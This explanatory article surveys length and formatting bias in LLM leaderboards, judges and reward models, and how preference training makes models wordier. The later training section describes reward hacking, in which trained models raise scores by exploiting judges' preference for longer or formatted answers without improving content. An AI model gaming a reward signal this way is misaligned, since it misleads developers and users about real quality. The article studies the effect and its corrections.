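A model's rank on SEAL Showdown is one plus the number of models clearly ahead of it, meaning those with higher scores and confidence intervals that don't overlap with its own. Before the adjustments, Gemini 2.5 Pro was clearly ahead of GPT-5 Chat, and no model was clearly ahead of Gemini. After all three adjustments, three models were clearly ahead of Gemini, including GPT-5 Chat, which led it by 53 points. This is still a fairly small lead, implying a win rate of about 58% for GPT-5 Chat against Gemini.

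Length explains most of Gemini's fall, since controlling for length alone also moved it to fourth. The Gemini models wrote the longest answers on average, and Gemini 2.5 Flash fell from fifth to tenth under the same control. Formatting mattered more for OpenAI's o3, whose answers often had no markdown. Controlling for formatting raised it from ninth to fifth, but the other adjustments cancelled the gain.

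Voters also preferred answers that took longer to load. Scale AI suggests that they may take the delay as a sign of careful thought. Another possibility is that slower models give better answers because they do more computation. On difficult prompts, the thinking versions of Claude beat the ordinary ones, though such prompts were too rare to give them an overall advantage. Controlling for loading time could therefore remove some credit for better reasoning, so it is more debatable than controlling for the number of headings.

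SEAL Showdown's users aren't typical of the general public. Nearly 89% were college-educated or in college, and their median age was 31. People who made fewer than 20 comparisons supplied 95% of the data. Only 12.4% of the prompts were about coding and 4% about reasoning. The preference for longer answers therefore extends beyond Arena's visitors and people who vote often, but the effect might differ on a leaderboard with more technical prompts.

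### Averages and individual voters

All of these adjustments estimate an average taste for style, although some people want short answers and others want long ones. If half the voters had a length coefficient of +0.8 and the other half −0.3, the regression would give roughly +0.25, close to Arena's actual estimate. Subtracting that average would leave a score that describes neither group's preferences well.

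Voters may also disagree about which models are best. *Personalized Benchmarking* (Gârbacea, Wang and Tan, 2026) studied 115 people who had each voted at least 25 times in a public 2023 Chatbot Arena dataset. It ranked the models separately for each person and compared these rankings with the overall one. With Bradley-Terry scores, the average rank correlation was only 0.04, and 57% of people had a correlation below 0.1. With Elo ratings, the average was 0.43.

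Gârbacea and colleagues conclude that the overall ranking is a poor guide for most people. They suggest that the Bradley-Terry model gives a lower correlation because it is more sensitive to individual preferences.

A simpler explanation is that each person cast too few votes to produce a reliable ranking. Users averaged 59 different prompts each, while the 20 models form 190 possible pairs, so most users never compared most of the pairs. Even if a user compares the same pair three times, the result can be misleading. If 60% of all votes favour model A over model B, a user with typical preferences will still pick B at least twice in three comparisons about 35% of the time.

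The two rating methods handle this shortage of data differently. In this study, Elo started every model at 1,000 and moved its rating by at most 32 points per vote, so a model with few votes stayed near the middle. Bradley-Terry can give an extreme score to a model that won its only two comparisons. Both methods used the same votes, and the Elo ratings agree moderately with the overall ranking, so the correlation of 0.04 can't mean that users have almost nothing in common.

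The study would be more convincing if it compared the real users with simulated users who vote according to the overall ranking, casting the same number of votes on the same pairs. If the simulated users' rankings also had low correlations with the overall ranking, chance could explain the result. If their correlations were much higher than the real users', the difference would show how much people really disagree.

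The dataset also contains far too few votes per person to show whether people differ in how much they prefer longer answers. With more votes, researchers could estimate a separate length coefficient for each voter. Gârbacea and colleagues analysed the topics and writing style of users' prompts, but not whether each user preferred longer answers.

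## Other corrections, and what statistical adjustment cannot establish

AlpacaEval and Arena both use regression to remove the effect of length from a model's score. Whether this makes the score fairer depends on why the longer answers won, which the verdicts alone can't show. The adjustment can distort a ranking even when the judge has no length bias.

### A judge that ignores length

Suppose a judge scores solutions to maths problems, giving 5 points for a correct answer and 2 more for worked reasoning, regardless of length. Three models each solve two problems correctly.

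| Model | Problem | Words | Worked reasoning | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 50 | No | 5 |
| A | 2 | 150 | Yes | 7 |
| B | 1 | 150 | Yes | 7 |
| B | 2 | 150 | Yes | 7 |
| C | 1 | 200 | No | 5 |
| C | 2 | 200 | Yes | 7 |

B has the highest average, 7, because it always shows its reasoning. A and C both average 6, and C pads its answers.

We can now fit a regression with a strength for each model and one coefficient for length. Only A's answers vary in length, and its longer answer scores 2 points more for 100 extra words, so the length coefficient is 2 points per 100 words. If all three models wrote 100 words on average, the regression predicts that A would still score 6, but B would fall to 6 and C to 4.

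B's lead was real. It disappears because reasoning takes words, so holding length fixed removes the credit for reasoning too.

The adjustment deducts 2 points from C for its length, even though C's padding never earned any. The regression has no term for worked reasoning, so it attributes A's 2 extra points to length. The adjustment therefore corrects for a length bias that this judge doesn't have.

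Adding worked reasoning to the regression would solve the problem in this example. C's two answers are equally long but score 2 points apart, so the length coefficient would drop to zero and adjusting for length would leave every average unchanged. With real answers, nobody can list every feature that makes an answer both longer and better. For this reason, LMSYS called its analysis of style observational.

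Some researchers claim more for the method. *From Sub-Ability Diagnosis to Human-Aligned Generation* (2025) fits this kind of regression to a judge's scores and calls the adjusted scores "free from length bias". *Towards Faithful and Controllable Personalization via Critique-Post-Edit Reinforcement Learning* (2025) says that AlpacaEval's method "explicitly removes length as a confounding factor". These claims assume that no feature missing from the regression affects both length and quality.

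*Detection != Reliable Control* (2026) is more careful, reporting its result both with and without adjustment for length and prompt. It disabled directions linked to empathy in a Gemma model's activations, and the score GPT-4o gave the model for cognitive empathy fell by 0.40. With length and prompt held fixed, the fall was only 0.13, and the confidence interval ran from a fall of 0.35 to a rise of 0.08.

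This doesn't show that two-thirds of the original fall was length bias. Changing the model also changed the length of its answers, and it takes words to show an understanding of someone's situation, so writing less may be part of how the model became less empathetic. The researchers also measured cognitive empathy with a classifier that doesn't reward length, and that score fell too. They warn that adjusting for length can't rule out other changes in the answers.

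An experiment can sometimes test directly whether length explains higher scores. In *Judging It, Washing It* (2025), model judges scored companies' climate disclosures, and greenwashed versions scored higher when the rewriting model was free to make them longer. The researchers doubled the length of 100 companies' responses by repeating the text. Most scores fell, so they attributed the higher scores to the added content. This result rules out a reward for word count itself, but the judges might still reward more fluent padding.

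### Whether presentation is part of quality

Even a perfect estimate of the effect of length wouldn't settle what a leaderboard should report. LMSYS describes one model that is accurate but terse and another that is less accurate but writes long, well-formatted answers. Which one should rank higher depends on the purpose of the ranking.

One view is that a ranking should measure only substance. *Brevity is the Soul of Inference Efficiency* (2026) treats how far a model falls under length control as a measure of how much its score depended on length instead of quality. Hu and colleagues also argue that a reliable metric should assess content without interference from length. On this view, a leaderboard should rank models by the adjusted score.

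The opposing view is that presentation is part of what users want. Numbered steps can make a repair guide easier to follow, and a beginner may need an explanation that an expert would skip. On this view, a leaderboard should report the unadjusted preferences, because the adjusted score describes a comparison that no voter made. LMSYS accepts that writing style affects people's preferences, and it published both rankings so that readers could see the two effects separately.

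The adjusted score is more useful to a developer who can control length through the prompt. One sentence in the prompt moved GPT-4 Turbo's raw win rate on AlpacaEval by 41 points, so a model's default length is a poor guide to what it can do. The unadjusted score is more useful to someone who will use a chatbot at its default length. Neither score measures accuracy, because both are calculated from preferences.

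Publishing scores with and without length control serves both groups. *Quality Determines Direction, Length Shapes Magnitude* (2026) reports both for a training method tested on Arena-Hard-v2, a benchmark with its own length-control option. On hard prompts, the method scored 20.4 with ordinary scoring and 17.3 with length control. Three alternatives scored 14.1, 16.6 and 16.9 with length control. Readers can see that length contributed to the method's score and that the method still led with length control, though by only 0.4 points over the closest alternative.

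### Matching the length of the reference answer

Instead of adjusting the verdicts afterwards, researchers can give the judge answers of similar length. Hu and colleagues did this with AdapAlpaca, a version of AlpacaEval with five reference answers for each instruction:

1. GPT-4 writes a reference answer in each of five ranges: 0–200, 200–400, 400–600, 600–800 and 800–1,000 words.
2. The tested model answers the instruction as usual.
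3. The judge compares the model's answer with the reference from the same range.

In the earlier example of the possibly offensive tweet, GPT-4 and the human raters chose different answers, but they agreed when the reference was also long.

The table shows win rates for three sets of GPT-4's answers. The human raters judged the answers against both AlpacaEval's ordinary reference and the length-matched one.

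| Instruction to GPT-4 | People, ordinary reference | Length-controlled win rate | People, matched reference | Judge, matched reference |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Be concise | 10.8% | 35.2% | 29.6% | 28.4% |
| Be detailed | 61.6% | 54.1% | 56.0% | 55.4% |
| Be detailed, relevant and logical | 66.7% | 49.4% | 58.9% | 57.8% |

With length-matched references, the judge's win rates differed from people's by about 1 point. The same was true for answers from Llama 3 70B and Qwen1.5 72B. With the ordinary reference, the difference had been 2 to 5 points, so matching the lengths brought the judge closer to human preference.

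Hu and colleagues also argue that the length-controlled win rate is unreliable, because it differs from people's verdicts on the ordinary reference by 7 to 24 points in this table. This comparison is unfair because people were comparing answers of different lengths, while the length-controlled win rate estimates what the win rate would be if the lengths were equal.

Judged against people's verdicts on matched answers, which are a better standard, GPT-4's length-controlled win rates are wrong by 2 to 10 points. The criticism is better supported for concise answers from the other two models, Llama and Qwen, whose length-controlled win rates are still 18 and 22 points too high. Those answers were probably almost always shorter than the baseline's, which would give the regression little evidence about answers of equal length.

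Matching has its own problems. A 20-word answer and a 190-word reference fall in the same range. GPT-4 may also have padded some references to reach the required length, which would make them easier to beat. GPT-4 both wrote the references and judged the answers, so its preferences could affect the result twice.

Matching answers by length does not avoid the causal objection either. People chose GPT-4's concise answers nearly three times as often when comparing them with short references as when comparing them with ordinary ones. The short references may have removed an unfair disadvantage, or they may have lacked the same useful information as the concise answers, so that the concise answers were no longer penalized for omitting it.

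Hu and colleagues also used AdapAlpaca to check whether the gains from preference training came from longer answers. For three sizes of the Tülu 2 model, training raised the win rate by 4.7 to 8.3 points against ordinary references and by 3.2 to 7.0 points against references of similar length. At least two-thirds of each gain remained after length matching.

### Rewriting an answer twice

Reber, Richardson and colleagues (2024), in *RATE*, measured how reward models respond to length by having GPT-4o rewrite each answer twice. A single rewrite usually changes more than the length, so they compared two rewritten versions with each other:

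1. Label each answer as long or short.
2. GPT-4o makes a short answer longer, or a long one shorter, with instructions to change nothing else.
3. GPT-4o reverses the change.
4. The reward model scores both rewrites, and the researchers subtract the shorter version's score from the longer one's.

The average of these differences is the estimated effect of length. It doesn't use the original answers' scores, so any improvement GPT-4o makes in every rewrite should cancel out.

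A test on film reviews shows why this helps. The researchers added typos only to reviews that began with a vowel, then estimated the effect of beginning with a vowel, which should be zero. One such review scored −7.6. GPT-4o changed its opening word and also fixed the typos, which raised the score to −5.6. Comparing the original with this rewrite would make an opening vowel appear to lower the score by 2 points. When GPT-4o restored the vowel, the score stayed at −5.6, so comparing the two rewrites gives the correct estimate of zero.

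Reber and colleagues also tested RATE on length, using a classifier that detects whether a review is positive and whose score should hardly depend on length. They resampled the reviews so that every positive one was long and every negative one was short. A plain comparison of long and short reviews then gave a large estimate for the effect of length, but RATE's estimate stayed near zero.

The method assumes that GPT-4o makes the same unwanted changes whether it lengthens or shortens an answer, and that these changes add the same amount to the reward in either case. The first assumption is questionable for length, because GPT-4o may add an explanation when it lengthens an answer and keep part of it when it shortens the answer again.

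This seems to have happened in one of the published samples. A list of the advantages of solid-state drives scored 0.134, the longer version 0.174 and the reshortened version 0.163. The estimated effect of length is 0.040 from a single rewrite and 0.010 from RATE. But the reshortened version still explains why a smaller drive is useful, while the original only mentions that smaller sizes are available. Some of the added content therefore appears in both rewrites and cancels out, so RATE may underestimate the effect.

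For several leading reward models of the time, simply comparing long and short answers gave much larger length effects than RATE did. Reber and colleagues suggest that length bias in reward models may be mainly an artifact of such comparisons. That is too strong as a general conclusion, because Bharadwaj and colleagues also compared double rewrites, and their four reward models still preferred the longer version far more often than people did.

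RATE also doesn't specify how much a reward model should value length. A large effect could be justified if the longer answers are more useful, and even a small effect could be a bias if readers dislike the extra text.

### Fixed penalties and thresholds

A length penalty subtracts a fixed amount from an answer's reward for every character. Huang, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Post-hoc Reward Calibration*, tested a penalty of 0.001 per character, so an answer loses 1 point more than a rival that is 1,000 characters shorter. On RewardBench, where a reward model has to pick the better of two answers, the penalty raised the average benchmark score of 33 reward models by 2.2 points.

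The right penalty depends on the scale of the rewards. A one-point penalty can reverse many verdicts if a model's rewards typically differ by 0.5, but almost none if they differ by 50. In the researchers' tests on AlpacaEval, the penalty left the reward model Eurus-RM-7b just as sensitive to verbosity prompts as before. For another, InternLM2-7B, it lowered the correlation with Arena's August 2024 ranking from 0.91 to 0.64.

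A length threshold ignores small differences in length and changes a verdict only when the gap is large. For example, a benchmark could turn a narrow win into a tie if the winning answer is more than 500 characters longer. A clear win would still count, so a much better answer would not be penalized for its length. The drawback is the sharp cut-off. A narrow win would stand at 499 extra characters but become a tie at 501, even if the extra words were useful.

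*WildBench* (2024), a benchmark built from difficult requests by real users, lets readers choose the length penalty. The paper lists scores with no penalty, and visitors to the online leaderboard can set their own. This allows for different views about whether length matters, but anyone who quotes a ranking has to state the setting.

### Subtracting the reward expected at each length

Huang and colleagues also developed a method that estimates the size of the correction from the reward model's own scores:

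1. Collect many answers that the reward model has already scored.
2. For each length, estimate the expected reward with a local regression, which gives the most weight to answers of similar length.
3. Subtract the expected reward from the answer's actual reward.

The corrected reward is *r* − *e*, where *r* is an answer's reward and *e* is the reward expected at its length. Suppose answers of about 500 characters average 2.0 and answers of about 1,500 characters average 3.2. A long answer that scores 3.5 is 0.3 above the average for its length, while a short one that scores 2.7 is 0.7 above, so the correction reverses their order and ranks the short answer higher.

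The local regression can fit a curve, so the value of an extra 100 characters can differ between short and long answers. It needs no new labels or retraining, and calibrating 300,000 answers took 30 seconds on a single processor.

On RewardBench, the local regression raised the average score of the 33 reward models by 2.93 points. The paper's headline gain of 3.11 points comes from applying the fixed penalty and then the local regression. A few models scored lower, by about a point at most.

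The method assumes that longer answers are, on average, neither better nor worse than shorter ones. RewardBench doesn't meet this assumption, since always picking the shorter answer is right 60% of the time. Any correction that favours shorter answers therefore has an advantage on this benchmark, whether or not it removes a bias.

The researchers also varied how much of the estimated length effect they subtracted. The average gain was largest, at 3.14 points, when they subtracted 1.4 times the estimate. Overcorrecting worked best because the right answers on RewardBench tended to be short, so we can't tell how much of the gain came from removing length bias. On a benchmark where the longer answer was usually right, the same correction might lower the score.

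The AlpacaEval results are better evidence, because they don't depend on that feature of RewardBench. Huang and colleagues used eight reward models to rank the 184 models on AlpacaEval's leaderboard. Calibrating one of the eight, FsfairX, raised its correlation with Arena's August 2024 ranking from 0.91 to 0.95. The local regression, applied to GPT-4's verdicts, gave nearly the same correlation (0.947) as AlpacaEval's length control (0.953), without using the identities of the models or instructions. Calibration didn't help every reward model, and Arena's voters had their own preferences about length.

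The causal objection also applies here. In the invented maths example, the average score is 5 at 50 words, 7 at 150 words and 6 at 200 words. Subtracting these averages gives all three models an average of zero, which removes B's real lead over the other two.

Huang and colleagues recommend changing the strength of the correction when users know that length and quality are related. For instance, if every prompt asks for a brief answer, the best answers will tend to be short. But to choose the right strength, users need to know how length and quality are related, and they can't learn this from the rewards alone.

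### Changing the judge's instructions

Researchers can also try to improve the judge before it gives a verdict. Soumik compared nine strategies, including a rubric, step-by-step reasoning, showing the answers in both orders and taking the majority of three verdicts. One strategy combined a rubric and step-by-step reasoning in a single prompt, ran it with the answers in both orders and recorded a tie if the verdicts conflicted.

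The table shows how often the judges matched human labels on 400 MT-Bench comparisons and the correct labels on about 200 LLMBar comparisons. In each LLMBar pair, one answer is clearly better, but the other is superficially appealing.

| Judge | MT-Bench, plain prompt | MT-Bench, combined | LLMBar, plain prompt | LLMBar, reasoning only | LLMBar, combined |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 58.0% | 69.5% | 74.0% | 87.0% | 78.0% |
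| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 63.5% | 71.0% | 80.0% | 83.0% | 81.0% |
| Llama 3.3-70B | 65.0% | 69.5% | 66.5% | 70.5% | 53.5% |
| GPT-4o | 65.0% | 65.7% | 73.4% | 76.4% | 65.3% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 66.0% | 65.5% | 83.5% | 83.5% | 76.5% |

On MT-Bench, the combined strategy raised agreement by 11.5 points for Claude and 7.5 for Gemini 2.5 Flash. Llama's gain of 4.5 points was no longer statistically significant after Soumik corrected for the number of comparisons. GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro had no significant gain from any strategy, although the test could have missed improvements of less than 4 or 5 points.

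The same strategy lowered accuracy on LLMBar for Llama, GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Pro. Running both orders turns conflicting verdicts into ties, and a tie is always wrong when one answer is clearly better. Step-by-step reasoning without the second order did at least as well as the plain prompt for all five judges. The best strategy therefore depends on the judge and on whether ties are plausible.

A judge can agree more often with people without becoming less biased towards length. Suppose half of 400 comparisons are between answers of nearly equal length. If a new prompt corrects 40 mistakes in that half and changes nothing else, agreement rises by 10 percentage points while the judge's preference for longer answers stays the same. Agreement could even rise because the judge became more biased towards length, if the human raters also favoured longer answers.

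Ties may explain part of Claude's result. When Soumik showed Claude the answers in both orders, without the rubric and reasoning, 32.8% of its MT-Bench verdicts were ties and it agreed with people 58.8% of the time. With the combined strategy, 12.5% were ties. If people had picked a winner in many of the comparisons Claude had called ties, replacing those ties with choices would raise agreement regardless of the answers' lengths.

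Soumik measured length bias separately on the expansion pairs and found no strategy that reduced it consistently across the judges. Even after adjustment for length, developers can inflate a judge's score in other ways, such as heavier formatting or a more assertive tone.

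## How training on length-biased judgements makes models wordier

When developers train a model on judgements that favour longer answers, the model learns to write longer answers. Adjusting a leaderboard for length doesn't undo this, because it changes only the scores.

### The feedback loop

The process has four steps:

1. People or model judges compare pairs of answers and choose the longer one more often than not.
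2. A developer trains a reward model on these choices, or trains the language model on the pairs directly.
3. Training makes high-scoring answers more likely, and many of these are long.
4. A judge with a similar preference for length compares the new model with the old one and reports an improvement.

Zhang, Xiong and colleagues (2024), in *From Lists to Emojis*, compared the lengths of preferred and rejected answers in preference data. In about 50,000 votes from Chatbot Arena, the preferred answers averaged 192 words and the rejected ones 160. In GPT-4's verdicts for AlpacaEval, the averages were 325 and 239. Some of the longer answers were probably better, so these gaps aren't all bias, but a model trained on the verdicts learns from the whole gap.

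Evaluating the new model with a length-biased judge can hide the problem. If the model's answers are longer but no better, the judge still rates them higher. The developer sees a higher win rate and may use the model to write the answers for another round of training.

*Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) treats a judge's score as the sum of an answer's true quality, the judge's biases and random noise. Training can raise a model's score by improving its answers or by exploiting the judge's biases. Researchers call the latter reward hacking. Length and formatting are especially easy to exploit because adding a paragraph or a list requires no new knowledge.

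### How a small preference becomes a large shift

In reinforcement learning, a model writes answers, a reward model or judge scores them, and training makes the high-scoring ones more likely. Developers usually add a penalty for moving away from the starting model, with a strength of β. Park, Ermon and colleagues (2024), in *Disentangling Length from Quality in Direct Preference Optimization*, give the solution that training aims for:

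new probability = starting probability × exp(reward / β) / *Z*,

where *Z* makes the probabilities add up to 1. A small β gives high-scoring answers much more weight.

Suppose the reward is *q* + λ*L*, where *q* is the answer's quality, *L* is its length in tokens and λ is the extra reward per token. Suppose also that the starting model's lengths follow a normal distribution with mean μ and variance *s*², and that length and quality are independent. The quality part of the weight then has no effect on the distribution of lengths, and the new distribution is proportional to

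exp( −(*L* − μ)² / (2*s*²) + λ*L* / β ).

Completing the square gives another normal distribution with the same variance and a mean of

μ + λ*s*² / β.

As an illustration with invented numbers, let λ be 0.002, *s* be 100 tokens and β be 0.1. The mean length rises by 0.002 × 10,000 / 0.1, or 200 tokens. If the starting model's answers averaged 300 tokens, the trained model's would average 500.

This shift comes from a mild preference for length. An extra 100 tokens raises the reward by 0.2, so by the Bradley-Terry formula a judge would choose the longer of two equally good answers only 55% of the time.

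| Setting | Change in average length |
|---|---|
| λ = 0.002, *s* = 100, β = 0.1 | +200 tokens |
| Stronger penalty for leaving the starting model (β = 0.5) | +40 tokens |
| Less varied starting lengths (*s* = 50) | +50 tokens |
| Reward falls with length (λ = −0.002) | −200 tokens |

The last row is relevant to some newer reward models. *One Bias After Another* found that some of these gave lower scores to verbose maths solutions, so training with them could push a model towards shorter answers on such problems.

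The formula is only a rough guide to real training. Lengths aren't normally distributed, developers often cap them, and training may stop well before it reaches the ideal solution. The reward for each extra token also shrinks or turns negative once answers become very long. And if the longer answers are better, some of the added length is an improvement.

### Training on length alone

Singhal, Xu and colleagues (2023) provided early evidence for the loop in *A Long Way to Go*. They trained Llama-7B, a small early model, with PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm. They used three datasets. WebGPT contains human preferences between answers to general questions, Stack contains technical answers ranked by upvotes, and RLCD contains synthetic preferences about conversations.

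One study separated length from other improvements by sorting answers by length into groups 20 tokens wide. It measured how much the reward rose within each group and averaged these gains. If a model raises its reward only by writing longer answers, the gain within the groups is zero.

| Dataset | Longer answer preferred in the data | Average tokens before PPO | Average tokens after PPO | Share of reward gain not due to length |
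|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 55.7% | 100 | 230 | 2% |
| Stack | 59.6% | 203 | 257 | 53% |
| RLCD | 63.1% | 59 | 94 | 27% |

The 2% for WebGPT is less reliable than it looks, because few answers from before and after training had similar lengths. Singhal and colleagues therefore repeated the training with a stronger penalty for moving away from the starting model, which kept the lengths closer together. The share rose to 15%, so length still accounted for most of the gain. On Stack, the starting answers were already close to the length limit, so the model had less room to gain reward by writing more.

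The researchers then replaced the reward model with a formula that looked only at length:

reward = 1 − | length / target − 1 |.

The reward is highest when the answer reaches a target length, which was 156 tokens for WebGPT. Another comparison used the longest of eight answers the starting model wrote to each prompt. Simulated annotators built on OpenAI models compared each version's answers with the starting model's on 500 prompts per dataset. The table gives the win rates, with average lengths in brackets.

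| Method | WebGPT | Stack | RLCD |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO with the learned reward model | 58% (230 tokens) | 58% (257) | 63% (94) |
| PPO with the length formula | 56% (118) | 59% (252) | 64% (98) |
| Longest of eight answers | 48% (141) | 57% (249) | 52% (117) |

A reward model trained on thousands of preferences did no better than a formula that didn't take the content of the answers into account, so a developer who looked only at win rates couldn't have told the two apart.

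Length alone doesn't explain these wins. On WebGPT, picking the longest of eight answers gave longer text than training with the length formula but won less often, so the training must have changed something else. Singhal and colleagues suggest that the penalty for moving away from the starting model discouraged repetitive text, so the model had to reach the target length by adding description. When they removed the penalty, WebGPT answers grew to 167 tokens and the win rate fell to 53%.

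The reward models also relied on length more than their training data seemed to justify. On WebGPT, people preferred the longer answer only 55.7% of the time, yet among eight answers to the same prompt the correlation between reward and length averaged 0.72. Most training pairs were too hard for the reward model, which scored the two answers almost equally. In most of the pairs on which it was confident, people had preferred the longer answer, and when it was confidently wrong, it had usually scored the longer answer higher. It may therefore have learned to rely on length from a small number of easy pairs.

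### Direct preference optimisation

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) trains a model on pairs of answers without a separate reward model. It raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, and compares both with their probabilities under the starting model. Each answer has an implicit reward,

β × log( probability under the new model / probability under the starting model ).

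Because DPO never scores new answers during training, it was unclear whether it would exploit length as PPO does. Park and colleagues tested this on Pythia 2.8B with two sets of human preferences, one for conversations (HH) and one for summaries of Reddit posts (TL;DR). The preferred answers were only slightly longer than the rejected ones, at 79.6 tokens against 75.7 in HH and 37.9 against 35.2 in TL;DR. But the trained models wrote answers about twice as long as those in the data. A smaller β made them even longer, as the formula for the shift predicts.

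The implicit reward had little or no correlation with length on the answers in the training data, but length explained 30 to 46% of the variation in the reward on answers that the trained models wrote. Park and colleagues conclude that DPO, like ordinary reinforcement learning, exploits errors in the reward on answers unlike those in the training data. The training pairs contain few very long answers, so they provide little evidence that such answers are bad.

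The win rates also fit this account. Within the first tenth of a pass through the HH data, the model's answers became almost twice as long as the starting model's. Its win rate, as judged by GPT-4, peaked at about the same point, while its answers kept getting longer. Park and colleagues suggest that the model trained with DPO quickly learned to exploit the judge's preference for length and then failed to learn subtler qualities.

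### Growth over several rounds

Many developers repeat preference training, using the latest model to write new answers. If each round also starts from that model, the shifts add up. In the invented example, the variance stays the same, so each round would add another 200 tokens, raising the average length from 300 tokens to 500, 700 and then 900.

In *Self-Rewarding Language Models* (2024), Llama 2 70B wrote answers, scored them with a judging prompt and was trained on the resulting preferences with DPO, for three rounds. The paper reports that the model became better at following instructions and judging. As evidence, it cites a higher AlpacaEval 2 score than many existing systems, but the paper appeared two months before AlpacaEval made length control its default.

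*Bootstrapping Language Models with DPO Implicit Rewards* (2024) uses this design as an example of how length can compound. Long answers that win in one round become training data for the next, so the model writes even longer ones. The paper's own method uses a DPO-trained model's implicit reward to choose winners and losers among new answers. Without a correction, the winners averaged 1,031 characters more than the losers. Subtracting a length penalty from the reward brought the difference to −21 characters, so the new pairs no longer favoured longer answers overall.

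*Iterative Length-Regularized Direct Preference Optimization* (2024) measured how answer length grew as a 7-billion-parameter model was trained. Without a length penalty, its answers were about three times as long as GPT-4's by the third round, and they contained meaningless repetition and needlessly complex reasoning. The raw win rate had risen quickly, but the length-controlled win rate was only 12%. With a penalty, length grew little, but the average reward still rose from −6.57 in the first round to −4.31 in the third, so the model didn't need much longer answers to score higher. It is less certain that the answers were better, since the reward came from a reward model with its own preferences.

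### How few biased pairs it takes

Formatting spreads through training in the same way, and Zhang and colleagues showed that this takes little biased data. They removed answers containing lists or bold text from preference data, then added pairs in which the preferred answer had a list and the rejected one was the same answer without it. They trained reward models on this mixture and repeated the experiment with bold text.

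The test for each reward model used 200 pairs that differed only in formatting. A reward model that ignores formatting should score about 50%.

| Biased pairs as a share of the data | Preferred the list | Preferred bold text |
|---|---|---|
| None | 51.0% | 57.5% |
| 0.14% | 71.5% | 61.0% |
| 0.35% | 74.0% | 66.0% |
| 0.70% | 77.5% | 88.0% |

The full dataset had 71,600 pairs before the researchers removed any, so 0.14% was at most about 100 pairs. Those pairs moved the preference for lists by 20 points, well beyond the sampling error of a 200-pair test. They have so much influence because the two answers in each pair differ only in whether they use a list. The answers in an ordinary pair differ in many ways, and a reward model could attribute the preference to any of them.

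Even with every formatted answer removed from the data, the reward model preferred bold text in 57.5% of comparisons, and a language model trained with it used more lists and bold text than before.

The training method also affected how strongly the bias spread. Offline DPO labels one large set of answers and trains on it once. Online methods such as PPO and repeated DPO keep generating and scoring new answers, so they can find and reinforce whatever the reward model scores highly. One round of online training on 20,000 prompts produced about as much formatting as offline training on 60,000, and further rounds produced more. Zhang and colleagues tested only small models, so the results don't show how strong the effect would be in large ones.

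Correcting one bias can leave another in place or make it worse. The reward model FsfairX preferred lists in 68.5% of Zhang's comparisons. A version retrained on data designed to remove several other biases preferred them in 84%.

### Corrections to the reward

Correcting the rewards after scoring, as Huang and colleagues did, leaves the reward model unchanged. Developers can also change how they train it.

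Singhal and colleagues tried several changes to the data and the training. One was to balance the preference data so that longer and shorter answers won equally often by the same margins. This worked well on Stack, where the trained model's answers averaged 148 tokens instead of 257 and won 57% of comparisons with ordinary PPO. On WebGPT, however, the balanced reward model's accuracy fell to 52.6%, barely better than guessing. On RLCD, answers became slightly shorter but won only 44% of comparisons.

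Changing PPO to produce shorter answers involved similar trade-offs. On WebGPT, tripling the penalty for diverging from the starting model cut the average length from 230 tokens to 120, and the answers won 45% of comparisons with ordinary PPO. Rescaling the rewards did better, with an average of 128 tokens and a win rate of 49%. Subtracting a length penalty from the reward made training fail on two of the three datasets. These win rates may overstate the loss of quality, because the simulated annotators could favour longer answers.

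ODIN, a 2024 method, trains a reward model with two outputs, called heads, one scoring quality and the other length. The sum of the two scores is trained to predict which answer people preferred. An extra term in the objective pushes the length score towards correlating with length and reduces the quality score's correlation with it. The developer then discards the length score and trains the language model on the quality score.

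Zhang and colleagues adapted the method to formatting by counting bold words or list items instead of tokens. Their first version greatly reduced the preference for bold text but made the reward model worse at judging answer quality. Fewer than 2% of answers contained bold text, so many training batches had none, which made the correlation unstable. The researchers fixed this by grouping the pairs that contained the formatting and skipping the correlation term for the rest. The table shows the results, including accuracy on four parts of RewardBench.

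| Reward model | Preferred bold | Preferred lists | Chat | Hard chat | Safety | Reasoning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No correction | 89.0% | 92.5% | 98.3% | 71.4% | 83.1% | 85.1% |
| Formatted answers deleted from the data | 49.0% | 52.5% | 92.2% | 64.4% | 75.5% | 81.4% |
| Two heads, bold only, first version | 56.0% | – | 84.2% | 63.3% | 75.8% | 81.0% |
| Two heads, bold and lists, with grouping | 50.5% | 53.0% | 97.2% | 72.8% | 82.9% | 89.7% |

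Deleting formatted answers lowered accuracy because it removed 57% of the training pairs. The final two-headed version removed nearly all of the preference for formatting with almost no loss of accuracy on this benchmark. However, the researchers had excluded test pairs in which only one answer was formatted, so the benchmark couldn't test whether the reward model still rewards useful formatting.

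ODIN's correction for length can likewise remove credit for useful detail, as adjusting a leaderboard can.

Two recent approaches train the reward model on examples that separate length from quality. In *Mitigating Length Bias in RLHF Through a Causal Lens*, Kim, Oh and Lee generate pairs of answers designed to separate content quality from verbosity. *Disentangling Length Bias in Preference Learning via Response-Conditioned Modeling* addresses the related problem that trained models often ignore explicit instructions about length. Its reward model learns to distinguish what people prefer in an answer's content from how long the user asked the answer to be. A model trained this way can then give 50 words or a full explanation, depending on what the user requests.

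### Corrections to preference optimisation

DPO has no separate reward model to correct, so Park and colleagues changed its objective. Let *m* be the implicit reward of the preferred answer minus that of the rejected one. Ordinary DPO minimizes −log logistic(*m*) for each pair. Their version minimizes

−log logistic( *m* + α × (length of preferred answer − length of rejected answer) ).

The new term attributes part of the preference to length. If α is 0.01 and the preferred answer is 50 tokens longer, the term adds 0.5. Before the model changes, the objective therefore predicts a 62% chance that this answer is preferred, so training on the pair shifts the model less towards it. If the preferred answer is shorter, the term is negative and the pair shifts the model more.

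The change is equivalent to subtracting α from the reward for every token. In the invented example, the shift in length becomes (λ − α)*s*² / β, which is zero when α is 0.002 and −100 tokens when α is 0.003. If half of the extra reward per token reflects useful content, an α that stops all growth also removes the reward for that content.

In Park's experiments, adding the length term with β unchanged raised the win rate slightly on HH and lowered it slightly on TL;DR, and neither change was statistically significant. A larger β can also keep answers short, but it prevents other improvements. Among models with answers of similar length, those with the length term had win rates nearly 20% higher on HH and 15% higher on TL;DR than those that relied on a larger β. Each comparison used only 256 answers from one small model, so the exact gains may not apply elsewhere.

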